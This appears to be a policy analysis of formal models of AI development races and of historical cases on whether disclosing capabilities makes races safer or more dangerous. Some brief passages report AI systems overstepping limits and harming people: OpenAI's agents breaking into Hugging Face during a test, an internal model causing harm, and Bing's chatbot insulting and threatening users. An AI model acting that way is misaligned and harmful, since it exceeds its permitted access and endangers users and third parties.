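A wider range of possible capabilities makes every race safer, because capability then matters more than cutting corners. But it helps less when the two states know each other's capability. Their race is then dangerous whenever they are close, at any level, whereas a race with private capabilities is dangerous only when both states are weak. As the range widens, the chance that both are weak falls much faster than the chance that they are close.

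The paper gives a condition for when public information becomes the riskier of the two, but the condition seems to have a misprinted cube where the paper's other formulas lead to a square. At an enmity of 0.9, public information becomes riskier above a maximum capability of about 2.8 under the printed condition. The other formulas put that threshold at about 1.44, and public information is already clearly riskier at a maximum capability of 2.

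The risk also depends on enmity. At an enmity of 0.3 and a maximum of 1.44, it is 19% when information is public and 27% when it is private. Countries or companies that could tolerate each other's success would therefore gain from openness even in this limiting case.

In every row, the race is safest when states don't know even their own capability, since a state that can't tell whether it is ahead has little reason to take risks. No disclosure rule could create that condition, because frontier developers test their own models and the law can only affect what they know about others.

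### How surely a small lead wins

A better performer doesn't always win. Research involves luck, and a team that is slightly behind may stumble on the right idea first. Emery-Xu and colleagues call the strength of the link between performance and victory decisiveness, or *m*. If one state's performance is ahead by *d*, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + e^(−*md*))

where e is about 2.718. With a lead of 0.1, the leader wins 52% of the time if *m* is 1, 73% if *m* is 10 and 99% if *m* is 50. The limiting case above is the one in which *m* is infinite.

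Close races are much safer in the model when decisiveness (*m*) is lower. A small cut in safety then adds little to a state's chance of winning, so neither state starts undercutting the other. If two equal states know that they are equal, each chooses a safety level of 2 / (*m*η), up to a maximum of 1, where η is enmity. With an enmity of 0.9, the risk of disaster is 78% when *m* is 10, 56% when *m* is 5 and zero when *m* is 2.

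Under private information the risk also falls as luck plays a larger part, but more slowly. Each state is already hedging against rivals of every possible strength, most of them not very close, so a small change in decisiveness has little effect on its choices. This is why openness is safer when decisiveness is low. With a maximum capability of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is safer than private when decisiveness, *m*, is below 6 and riskier when it is above. At 6, a state with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time, so decisiveness doesn't have to be extreme for secrecy to be safer. The two risks become equal again as *m* approaches infinity, and at these values of capability and enmity openness adds the most risk at some finite *m* above 6.

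The researchers expect decisiveness to be low when a field is new and high when developers are improving something they already understand. They use the atomic bomb as an example. Around 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much extra effort would help. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast how long the remaining work would take, and it spent accordingly.

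Nobody has measured decisiveness in AI, and the evidence is mixed. The improvement in OpenAI's log-perplexity scores, which the company credits mainly to long-term investment, is a sign of high decisiveness. But those scores don't reliably predict what a model will be able to do, and the leader on Epoch AI's index changes often. Competitors who keep being overtaken have some reason to think a small lead won't decide the race. They might change their minds if one of them announced that its models could do AI research without help. The announcement would reveal the company's level, but it might also persuade everyone that the race was nearly over. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid, certain progress can make a race more dangerous.

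They also consider races in which the loser's carelessness matters, because both sides test dangerous technology along the way. These races are more dangerous under all three information conditions, because each state bears only part of the consequences of its own safety decisions and so takes fewer precautions. In the limiting case, with a maximum capability of 1.44, an enmity of 0.9 and neither state knowing its capability, the risk is 20% if only the winner's safety counts and 56% if the loser's counts equally. AI looks more like the second situation, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, long before anyone had won the race.

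The model is limited as evidence about disclosure because, in its private condition, each state knows only the range of levels its rival might have, whereas AI developers can already test each other's released models. A disclosure duty might provide decisive information in a very close race, but in most races it would change beliefs less than the move from private to public in the table.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also report an earlier model by Stafford and others that partly contradicts theirs. In that model, the race lasts for some time and competitors always know each other's level. A wide gap between them lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. Learning that one of them is far ahead might therefore not calm bitter rivals.

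### When rivals can answer back

In a race that happens once, nobody can respond to what a rival does. But AI companies release several models a year and watch each other closely, so a company tempted to speed up has to consider whether its rivals will follow. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a September 2026 paper by Fudenberg and Koh, models this with two companies that can change speed at any time and run no risk if they go no faster than safety knowledge advances.

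Part of the paper deals with hidden internal models. Each company's progress becomes visible to the other only after a fixed lag, *L*, when it releases the model. Both companies start by pacing at *g*, the speed at which safety knowledge advances when top speed is 1, and then one secretly switches to top speed. For a period of *L* its rival sees nothing and keeps pacing. By the time the first faster model comes out, the cheat is ahead by

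*L*(1 − *g*)

The rival then switches to top speed too, so the cheater keeps its lead and earns higher profits until a disaster ends the business for both.

If safety knowledge advances at half of top speed and models stay hidden for six months, a developer that cheats on a shared pace gains a lasting lead of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 years, or three months of progress at top speed. If models stay hidden for a year, the lead is six months. Longer secrecy makes cheating more rewarding, so the shared pace is harder to keep.

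Whether companies are tempted enough to break a shared pace depends on the risk of disaster. Suppose that top-speed progress raises a company's profits at a rate of 30% a year and lowers its rival's at a rate of 20%, that companies discount future profits by 20% a year, and that disasters strike at a rate of 6% a year whenever AI models run ahead of safety. Under the model's formulas, pacing together is then worth 6.67 times a year's starting profit. With a lag of six months, secretly breaking the pace is worth 6.56 times that profit, so both companies would keep to it. With a lag of a year, breaking it is worth 6.86 times, so each company would want to do so. The longest lag they could tolerate is about eight months.

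These numbers are invented, and the answer is very sensitive to them. If the yearly rate of disaster were 5.5%, the longest tolerable lag would be four months. Below 5%, companies would do better racing side by side than pacing, so no lag would be short enough. At 15% or more, pacing would last however long the lag, because a company would rather stay within safe limits than run ahead. Disclosure makes a difference only between 5% and 15%, and nobody knows whether AI companies face a rate in that range. If they are near its lower end, the gap between internal and public models, estimated earlier at two to five months, is about the size of lag that would matter.

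Even in this part of the model, a short lag makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it. Racing is also an equilibrium, however short the lag, because a company that expects its rival to race may do best by racing too. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before release, for example through embedded evaluators.

A more serious weakness is that their theory assumes a hidden model earns no money and endangers nobody until its release. But an internal model can speed up research on its successor, so a developer that cheats in secret benefits sooner and may build a bigger lead than *L*(1 − *g*). An internal model can also cause harm, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. Both facts strengthen the case for detecting hidden models quickly. However, the risk of harm also gives the developer a reason to hesitate, so the overall effect on its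 temptation to cheat isn't obvious.

### When nobody wants to stop first

Two months earlier, in *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied a different kind of information, namely whether a rival has stopped. In their model, two companies develop at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. Only further development can cause a disaster, so the danger ends once both have stopped. The companies keep earning money from the technology they already have.

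If each company sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain point. A company that stops there knows that its rival will notice and, with nobody left to outrun, will prefer to stop too. The argument also works for more than two companies.

It becomes weaker when news travels slowly. The company that stops first gives up ground while its rival carries on unaware, and it remains exposed to the disaster that the rival might cause. If the average delay is long enough, two companies can be stuck in an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain, even though both would have stopped if they could see each other. That happens when the rate at which news arrives is below

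*r*α / (λ − α + β)

Here *r* is the rate at which companies discount the future, λ is the rate of disaster, and α and β are the rates at which profits rise with a company's own progress and fall with its rival's. In the paper's example, *r* is 0.1, λ is 1, α is 0.5 and β is 0.25, which makes the threshold 1/15. Endless racing is then possible only if news takes more than 15 units of time on average, though racing companies would expect a disaster after only one. If companies are more impatient and the danger is smaller (an *r* of 0.3 and a λ of 0.55), the average delay only has to exceed two units.

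Even with faster news, each company would rather stop second, since it can gain a little ground while it waits for confirmation that its rival has stopped. But that gain shrinks as news speeds up, and so does how far companies go past the point where they should have stopped.

Fudenberg and Koh then let each company suspect that the other is irrational and will never stop. In this case, more transparency can do harm. Suppose that both companies plan to stop on an agreed date. Either could wait, developing past that date until it hears that the other has stopped. If news travels slowly, waiting is dangerous, because the company keeps developing for a long time and might cause a disaster. If news travels fast, waiting carries little risk, and the plan fails because it depends on neither company waiting.

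With the numbers from the example and about an 8% chance that the rival is rational, rational companies can still stop together on the agreed date if news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If it takes less than that, one company can stop first because it expects a rational rival to follow quickly.

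The reasoning is relevant to any agreement that relies on partial openness, though few people would want to base a policy on an 8% chance, and the damage occurs only within a range of low trust levels. A modest improvement in what companies know about each other might tempt them to wait and see, while a larger one would let them act first. The kind of information also matters. A single test score wouldn't show that a company had stopped training, but a series of reports in which its best internal model never improved might.

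### How people behave in a race

Game theorists assume that competitors calculate well. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested real people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited volunteers online and paired them to play companies developing a technology. The analysis covers 338 people and 2,888 decisions.

In each round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe one 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also earned more money that round, whatever the opponent did. After the fifth round, the game had a 20% chance of ending each round. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, but could then suffer a setback that wiped out all their earnings. The probability of a setback rose with the player's share of unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60%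 or 90% depending on the group.

The researchers registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. People weren't noticeably safer when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general willingness to take risks, measured by a separate task, didn't predict their choices. People in the 10% group, which the researchers added later, did choose unsafe development more often.

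The paper's title comes from an exploratory analysis that the researchers ran afterwards. The clearest pattern is imitation. In the fullest version of the analysis, a player's odds of choosing unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just done so. The evidence for an effect of position is much weaker. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step ahead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this was only just statistically significant, and no longer significant when the researchers left out each player's first choice. After a round in which the player had been unsafe, the estimates instead link being ahead with slightly more unsafe choices. So the experiment gives some support to the idea that falling behind makes people reckless, but less than the title suggests.

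The experiment also can't show whether disclosure makes a race more dangerous, because every player always saw the opponent's position, previous choice, accumulated risk and earnings. Testing that would need a second group that played without this information. Players responded most clearly to their opponent's conduct, and they were more likely to switch to safe play after the opponent made a safe move, as well as to unsafe play after an unsafe one. Rivals can learn from a published capability level how far ahead a company is, but not how careful it has been. If real companies behaved like these volunteers, reports about safety work might calm a race more than reports about capability would, provided that the safety work was good.

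Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven AI language models play the same game and extended it to groups of three, four and five. The models behaved very differently from one another, and adding competitors had no consistent effect. Some could recite the rules but lost track of the state of the race, and giving them correct arithmetic changed their choices. Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory, and the findings can't show how a larger group of companies would behave.

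### Why the models disagree

The two families of models differ most when two equal rivals can observe each other perfectly. In the limiting case of the one-shot race, these rivals abandon safety altogether. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, they can keep to a safe pace indefinitely if the danger is great enough.

The difference is what a competitor can do with the information. In the one-shot race, each state learns where its rival started, chooses how much safety to aim for and then finds out who won. It can't promise to be careful if the rival is careful, because the rival will never get the chance to reward it. When companies compete repeatedly, each can use information about the other's recent progress to punish cheating, which gives both a reason not to cheat. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that information can make everyone better off when agreements are possible.

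AI development in 2026 looks more like the repeated game. Companies have responded to each other's releases within weeks or months, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both talked publicly about pacing. That might change if AI took over AI research and progress became very fast, because a company that discovered cheating might have no useful way to respond. The last stretch of the race would then be a one-shot game with high decisiveness, the conditions under which openness between close rivals is most dangerous.

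That suggests that the value of disclosure depends on timing. Disclosure that begins early, while the leaders can still react to one another, could help them agree on a pace, but if it begins in the final months, they might only learn how close they are. Nobody has built a model that includes both stages, though, and the suggestion assumes that competitors could recognise the final stage when they reached it.

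### What the models leave out

These models assume that every report is true, but real competitors would have reasons to lie. In the one-shot race, a leader has a motive to exaggerate, because it wants its rival to believe that the gap is hopeless. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that Soviet boasting about missiles in the 1950s, which American officials couldn't check, encouraged the United States to build more of them. In the repeated game, a company that has secretly broken the agreed pace wants to look slow, so it has a motive to understate its progress. It could do this by making its AI model underperform on tests. An understated report would bring back the lag that disclosure was meant to remove, and a rival that had come to rely on the reports would be worse off than before. Verifying reports is therefore at least as important as publishing them.

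The models also assume that both sides have the same information, which wouldn't be true under a law in only one country. If American companies had to publish their capability levels while Chinese companies kept theirs secret, the Chinese companies could judge exactly how close they were, and the Americans would have to guess. None of these models covers that case, and the reasoning in the one-shot race doesn't clearly show whether the risk would rise or fall. A distant rival might relax, while a close one might cut its safety work without the leader noticing.

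In the repeated game, a shared pace survives only if neither company would gain by cheating, and each company's temptation to cheat depends on how long its own progress stays hidden. Publishing the leader's results removes only the leader's temptation, so the pace would be no easier to sustain than before unless the silent company's models reach the market quickly. One-sided disclosure could still help American companies trust one another, which has some value when several of the leading developers are American.

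Both main models have two competitors, but the real race has more. In a one-shot race, extra competitors make a close finish more likely. If capabilities are distributed at random within a range, the gap between the best and second best is on average a third of the range with two competitors and a sixth with five. With a range of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, those average gaps would allow the leader a safety level of about 0.53 with two competitors and 0.27 with five, if only the top two mattered. With more competitors, public information would therefore be more likely to reveal a gap small enough to set off undercutting.

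In a repeated race, extra competitors make it harder to punish a cheat without punishing everyone, because any company that speeds up in response also breaks the agreed pace for the others. The leaders would also have to watch companies that are too far behind to care about the agreement but might catch up later. If several caught up at once, all of them would have to join the agreement for it to hold.

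## What rivals, imitators and thieves did once a capability was known

Governments and companies have often learned that a rival had a powerful new technology, and their responses are some evidence of how they might react to published AI capability levels. For each case, it helps to ask what was revealed, who reacted, how fast, and whether they would have done the same anyway. Historians can usually establish the reactions and their dates, but not what would have happened otherwise, for example without Sputnik in 1957. They also tend to remember the cases in which rivals reacted, since few people write books about the others.

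### Arms races, open and secret

The one-shot race model of Emery-Xu and colleagues suggests that information about capabilities leads rivals to take less risk when they are far apart and more when they are close. They illustrate it with four historical cases, sorted by what the competitors knew and how far behind the weaker one was, and judge how much risk the weaker one took in each.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
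|---|---|---|
| Capabilities secret | Low risk: South Africa's nuclear programme | High risk: the race for intercontinental missiles |
| Capabilities known | High risk: the space race | Low risk: countries that joined the nuclear non-proliferation treaty |

The pattern fits their theory neatly, but they picked the cases to illustrate it, and each one is messier up close.

In October 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, he hoped the Americans would decide they were too far behind to compete. The Americans couldn't check the claim, and their air force privately estimated that the Soviets could have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959, so the United States hurried to build its own. In 1961 it discovered that the Soviet Union had 4 missiles, compared with its own 40.

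The timing of the build-up gives reason to doubt how much the boast mattered. The United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, and it built nearly all of them after learning that it was ahead. A false belief may have started the build-up, but it can't have kept it going.

Khrushchev made his boast in the same month that the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, so the missile race and the space race weren't separate cases. According to NASA's history of its origins, many Americans took the launch as proof that the Soviets already had a working intercontinental missile, a much larger ability than the one they had demonstrated. The chairman of the Senate's Armed Services Committee said the country now knew "beyond a doubt" that the Soviets had such a missile.

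Emery-Xu and colleagues write that Sputnik caught American policymakers by surprise. The CIA says in *Sputnik* (2017), which accompanied a release of declassified documents, that the launch stunned the public and the press but not officials. The CIA has an obvious interest in saying so, but dated documents support it. The broadcaster VOA reports that an intelligence estimate of December 1955 predicted a Soviet satellite by 1958, and that another in March 1957 found that Moscow could launch one before the end of the year.

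American officials had therefore known roughly what their rival could do for almost two years without rushing to do it first. President Eisenhower told reporters after the launch that the Soviets had merely "put one small ball in the air". He had already privately asked for an army rocket to launch an American satellite, but the order took a month to reach the army's missile centre. By then the Soviets had launched a second satellite, carrying a dog. The first American satellite reached orbit at the end of January 1958, just under four months after Sputnik.

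The United States would probably have launched a satellite even without Sputnik. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles pointed out that the country had been working on one for two years and expected to launch it during the International Geophysical Year, which ended in December 1958. Sputnik may have brought that launch forward by some months, but its larger effect was on politics. Lyndon Johnson, then the Senate Democratic leader, started planning an investigation the night Sputnik went up, and the editor of *Aviation Week* demanded that Americans hear the facts about where they stood in the race.

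On this reading, public alarm drove the race more than any new information officials received. Defenders of secrecy can fairly take that as a warning about publishing capability levels. Supporters of disclosure can reply that Sputnik was such a shock partly because the government had kept its forecasts private. One case is not enough evidence to decide between them.

A rival's success also helped start the race for the hydrogen bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, much earlier than Washington had expected. Stalin announced nothing, but American aircraft detected the fallout. An advisory committee under the physicist Robert Oppenheimer opposed building the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. Its supporters' best argument was that the Soviets might already be ahead, since the Americans did not know how far Soviet work on the hydrogen bomb had got. President Truman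 sided with the supporters five months after the Soviet test.

Secrecy can start a race too. The United States built the atomic bomb partly because it feared that Germany would get there first. Albert Einstein, who had helped to alert President Roosevelt to the danger, said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the historian David Holloway describes how little the Germans were doing. By one estimate their project involved about 1,000 people. When the armaments minister asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg in 1942 what he needed, Heisenberg named a very small sum. The Americans were spending up to 0.4% of their national income to beat a rival that was barely competing. No disclosure rule would have helped, because nobody would have believed a German progress report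 in wartime. But the case shows that hiding a project doesn't stop rivals from racing against it, and they may overestimate its progress.

South Africa is the best case for concealment. It pursued nuclear weapons in secret from 1971, assembled its first in 1979 and had six by 1990, then dismantled them. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that no rival tried to match it and that foreign governments did little beyond an American embargo on nuclear fuel. But secrecy may explain little of this. South Africa's neighbours couldn't have built a bomb even if they had known about the programme. The programme was also partly exposed in 1977, when a Soviet satellite spotted a test site in the Kalahari. The Soviet Union and the United States pressed South Africa not to use the site, but no arms race followed.

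The evidence from countries that joined the non-proliferation treaty is similarly hard to interpret. Argentina and Brazil had the technical ability to build nuclear weapons but chose not to. Emery-Xu and colleagues think it helped that everyone could see how far ahead the nuclear powers were. But the treaty also offered its members civilian nuclear technology, and countries that broke the rules risked retaliation. These incentives might have been enough to dissuade Argentina and Brazil without any knowledge of the gap. And North Korea pursued nuclear weapons despite knowing it was far behind.

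### ChatGPT, DeepSeek R1 and Mythos

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it had a million users within five days. Google's managers treated its success as an emergency. In February 2023 Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, and a day later Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, put one into its search engine, Bing. The Chinese company Baidu followed in March. Google and Microsoft had rushed. Bard made a factual mistake in its own advertisement, and Microsoft had to shorten Bing's conversations after the chatbot insulted and threatened some users.

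ChatGPT clearly set off a race, but it revealed little about capability that rivals didn't already know. OpenAI had finished training the underlying model early in 2022 and had been selling access to similar ones for months. Google had demonstrated a conversational model called LaMDA in 2021, and Anthropic reportedly had an equally capable model in-house. All of them could have launched a chatbot earlier. They learned from ChatGPT how many people wanted one, which they could not have learned from published test scores.

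DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released a model called R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 worked through problems at length before answering, and on many tests it came close to o1, OpenAI's best public model of that kind. A week later, the chip company Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day. President Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry. In February the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, included DeepSeek's founder in a televised meeting with business leaders.

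OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to DeepSeek's R1 by saying the company would bring forward some releases, and on 31 January it launched a small reasoning model called o3-mini. But OpenAI had said in December that it expected to launch o3-mini around the end of January, so at least that release wasn't a reaction to R1. The case is also weak evidence about the effects of capability reports, because DeepSeek had published R1's weights and a paper on how it trained the model, which let competitors use and copy R1 as well as see its scores.

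In April 2025, OpenAI changed its Preparedness Framework so that it could relax some safeguards if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable ones. In doing so, OpenAI came close to admitting that a rival's conduct can affect a company's safety standards, though it attached conditions, including that it would publicly acknowledge any such relaxation. There is no evidence that R1 caused the change. The exception would apply if a rival released a dangerous model, not if it only said it had one.

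Claude Mythos Preview is the case closest to the disclosure that reformers want, because in April 2026 Anthropic published what the model could do while keeping it from most people. The British government's testers reported 23 days later that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had roughly matched it at hacking. Developers take months to plan, train and test a frontier model, so OpenAI must have been well into developing GPT-5.5 before Anthropic's announcement, and the model can't have been largely a response to it.

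The announcement might still have affected how OpenAI released its model. OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 widely, although Anthropic had decided that a model with similar hacking ability was too dangerous for general sale. OpenAI may have wanted to avoid losing customers to Anthropic, or it may have trusted its own safeguards. Outsiders can't tell from the dates alone.

Governments' reactions take much longer to become public. In August 1945 Stalin signed an order of the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945) that made a small atomic project a national priority, but the order was not published until 1995. If Mythos persuaded anyone in Beijing or Washington to expand a secret AI programme, the evidence may take just as long to appear.

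### Proof that it can be done

Before the war, physicists in several countries knew that splitting uranium atoms might set off an explosive chain reaction, but they didn't know whether anyone could make a practical weapon from it. Henry DeWolf Smyth, the Princeton physicist who wrote the American government's official account of the bomb project, considered the bombing of Hiroshima "the great disclosure" because it answered that question. Hiroshima is the natural test of Bostrom's argument that knowing something is feasible can help a rival.

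The Soviet Union learned that an atomic bomb was feasible years before one was built. In July 1941 a committee of British physicists concluded that 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium was enough for a bomb. A spy got the report to Moscow by October. According to Holloway, nobody there acted on it, partly because the German army was advancing on the city. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, also suspected that his British spies' information was too good to be true. Stalin approved a small project a year later, after reports of German work reached him by another route. In early 1945 it employed 1,000 people at most, and that May its leaders asked for about 400 more in the main laboratory.

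Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed an order that put Beria in charge of a special committee on the atomic bomb, created a directorate to run the new industry, and sent geologists to look for uranium at home and abroad. In January 1946 Stalin told Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, to spare no expense. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the project, about a third of them mining uranium in Eastern Europe.

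Moscow largely ignored a secret report that a bomb could be built, but reacted at once when the Americans used one. That seems to support the fear that proof of a capability spurs rivals to pursue it. But Hiroshima was also a threat, since it showed that the United States had the weapon and was willing to use it. The end of the war with Germany had also freed people and money. And Kurchatov had been reading stolen documents since late 1942 and already thought the bomb much more feasible than Soviet scientists had believed, so its feasibility can't have been the main news for him, though it may have been for Stalin.

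A developer's unverified claim about an internal model is more like the British report than Hiroshima. Rivals have reason to suspect exaggeration and may do nothing. The claim would be harder to dismiss if independent assessors had confirmed it, so verification makes disclosure more useful to rivals as well as to the public.

Publishing a method helped rivals much more directly. Around 1940 Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee physicist working in Britain, published a way to calculate how much uranium could sustain an explosion, after wondering whether he should. Two Soviet physicists, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, used it to work out, without needing spies, that about 10 kilograms would be enough. A statement that a bomb was possible wouldn't have given them the calculation.

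### The Smyth Report and the hidden reasoning of o1

The American government published Smyth's account of the Manhattan Project on 12 August 1945, six days after Hiroshima. Scientists had wanted it published because they thought citizens couldn't make decisions about atomic weapons without the basic facts. Security officers expected so many people to talk after the war that total secrecy would fail, so they wanted an official text that set the limit on what people could reveal. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, warned in the foreword that people who revealed more would face severe penalties.

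According to the historian Alex Wellerstein's Nuclear Secrecy Blog (2012), the censors kept the basic nuclear physics in the Smyth Report but removed the work on bomb design, the metallurgy and much of the chemistry. Smyth himself left out most of the numerical constants. The plutonium works at Hanford used a fifth of the Manhattan Project's resources but gets two paragraphs in the published report.

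Groves worried less about revealing general facts, such as which methods of producing bomb material had worked, because he thought newspapers would soon report them. Critics objected at the time that these facts mattered more than the details, since anyone who knew which route led to a bomb would discover the details along the way. The report therefore revealed more than a capability level would, because readers learned which approaches to try. Hiroshima had shown them only that one of the approaches worked.

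Soviet officials quickly had the Smyth Report translated. Wellerstein writes on the Nuclear Secrecy Blog that they compared two American editions. The first said that an unexpected effect had nearly stopped the Hanford reactors, but censors cut that sentence from the second. The Russian translators worked mainly from the second edition but put the sentence back. An American physicist who checked the translation in 1948 concluded that the Soviets had read very closely and that it was a mistake to hope they would miss something. The censors had probably drawn attention to the sentence by deleting it.

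In *Publication of the "Smyth Report"* (1962), Smyth defended his report. He thought nobody could estimate how much other countries had gained from published information or from spies, but that both probably mattered less than knowing the basic principles and being certain that a bomb would work. He pointed out that the Soviet Union had built a hydrogen bomb very quickly, although the United States had never officially published anything about how to make one. He also credited the report with making possible an open debate that ended in civilian control of atomic energy. Smyth was not a neutral judge of his own report, but he conceded that continued secrecy might have delayed other countries by a few months or even a year or two, which is similar to estimates of how much time spying saved the Soviets.

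OpenAI tried a comparable controlled release with o1 in September 2024. It published o1's test scores and let customers use the model, but showed them only a summary of its reasoning, partly, it said, for competitive advantage. It also said that o1 improved with more reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good answers, and with more time to think. Like Smyth, OpenAI left out the details but revealed the general approach.

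DeepSeek previewed a reasoning model 69 days after OpenAI's o1 came out. Another Chinese company, Alibaba, released one the following week, and Google had one by December. DeepSeek released the full version of its model, R1, 130 days after o1. Hiding o1's reasoning protected OpenAI's lead for about two to four months, if at all.

It's hard to say how much the announcement helped these rivals. DeepSeek was already working in the same direction, having published research on reinforcement learning for mathematics in February 2024, seven months before o1. The high scores may have persuaded its managers to put more people and chips into that work, and the hint about reinforcement learning may have saved them some failed experiments. Customers' access to o1 let competitors measure exactly what they had to match. A law requiring developers to publish capability levels would reproduce only the effect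 of the scores, which nobody can separate from the effects of the hint and the access.

### What thieves needed to know

Soviet spies were inside the American bomb project while its existence was still secret, so Moscow had no public announcement to guide it. Its most valuable source, Klaus Fuchs, was a physicist on the British team who was working at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, by 1944. Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), summarising Holloway's research, reports that he passed on how to set off a bomb by compressing its core with ordinary explosives, along with a sketch and important dimensions.

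Hiroshima did make the Soviets want more stolen secrets. In August 1945, Stalin ordered Beria to organise foreign spying to get fuller information about atomic bombs and the uranium industry. Spying helped a good deal, though estimates of how much are rough. *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*, a newspaper story from November 1950, quotes the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, who thought Fuchs had saved the Soviets one to two years. Holloway estimates that all the stolen secrets together saved them months or even years. For comparison, Kurchatov believed that a hundred tons of uranium oxide that Soviet scientists found hidden in Germany had saved him a year on his first reactor.

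There is less evidence from the AI industry. RAND's 2024 study on securing model weights lists 38 ways attackers might steal them, and ranks attackers from amateurs to the best-funded state agencies. It is the standard reference on how well companies need to protect themselves, but it covers what attackers could do, not how they choose targets. There is better evidence of thefts of documents, internal messages and the answers that models give.

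In January 2026 an American jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing more than 1,000 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres. Prosecutors said he began copying them in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT made large language models famous. As an employee, he could tell the technology was valuable without a published benchmark.

A hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and took details of employees' discussions about the company's technology. ChatGPT had already made OpenAI world famous, which may have attracted the hacker, but nobody has established the motive. OpenAI told its staff that spring but not the public, who learned of the breach from the press more than a year later.

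The best evidence about how imitators choose a target comes from the copying of model outputs. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on answers collected from a better one. Companies routinely distill their own models, but most developers forbid customers to distill theirs. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had some evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. DeepSeek's researchers have denied copying o1's reasoning, which OpenAI had hidden from users in any case.

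Anthropic made a much more detailed accusation in February 2026, saying that DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It also said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's effort, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. These figures are Anthropic's own, and it has commercial and political reasons to emphasise Chinese copying. If the figures are right, imitators watch product launches very closely. But they can only copy answers from a model they can use, so publishing an internal model's capability level would give them nothing to collect and would at most tell them what to wait for.

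Published capability levels don't seem to have guided any of these thieves. They had inside access, or could tell from released products and public fame which companies were worth targeting. But this is limited evidence, because a spy who chose a target based on a published score would be unlikely to say so, and the thefts that become public may not be typical. Until recently, a famous company's released models were also a fairly good guide to what it had in-house. If developers stopped releasing their best models, a capability report might become the only public sign of which company had something worth stealing, and there is no past example of that situation.

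*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a forum post comparing the two technologies, argues that spying probably makes accidents more likely because it narrows the leader's advantage and makes competitors more hostile to each other. The post also warns that secrecy meant to stop spies may make AI systems more opaque, and that measures against spying may backfire if they drive scientists away from conscientious projects. A company that hid its capability levels in response to spying would take on those risks for a measure that, on this record, seems unlikely to stop many thieves.

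### When a country gains by showing what it has

Military planners have long had to decide whether to reveal a secret weapon. Hiding it keeps the enemy from preparing for it, but a hidden weapon can't frighten anyone or reassure an ally. In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), the political scientists Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long ask when a country in a long peacetime rivalry does better to reveal what it has. They concentrate on "clandestine" capabilities. Unlike a tank, a clandestine capability such as a trick for jamming missiles may stop working once the enemy learns about it.

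They expect a country to be more likely to reveal a capability if it could replace that capability with something similar and if it doubts that the rival can respond effectively.

*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) gives examples of both concealing a capability and revealing one. In the early 1980s, according to East German intelligence, the United States had a programme for interfering with the Soviet military's command systems. It kept the programme secret because the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration revealed that it had been listening to Soviet air defence radio. It did so because the recordings proved that Moscow was lying, the United States had other ways to listen, and the Soviets would be slow to change their procedures.

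A country can also show what a weapon does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft were effective while feeding them false information about the technology. In 1988 the CIA found no evidence that the Soviets had developed a counter. Holmes (2020) argues in *Article Review 145* that concealing and revealing aren't all-or-nothing choices. A navy can prove that it can hit ships from hundreds of miles away without publishing the missile's technical data. Supporters of disclosure likewise want developers to reveal how capable their models are without revealing how they trained them.

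A rival that learns only that a capability exists may still learn enough to defeat it. During the 1960s the US Navy was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines. When a spy ring told Moscow, the Soviets could respond by making their submarines quieter, and the Americans took years to recover some of the tracking ability they had lost.

Revealing a capability can also be a way to manipulate a rival. An article on War on the Rocks recommends showing some weapons selectively so that adversaries doubt their own plans and waste money in response, and cites the unveiling of the B-2 bomber and F-117 stealth aircraft as successes. A country might likewise announce an AI capability to make its competitors spend badly. Outsiders would have to consider that possibility whenever a developer or government chose what to publish, and less often if the law required everyone to disclose the same things.

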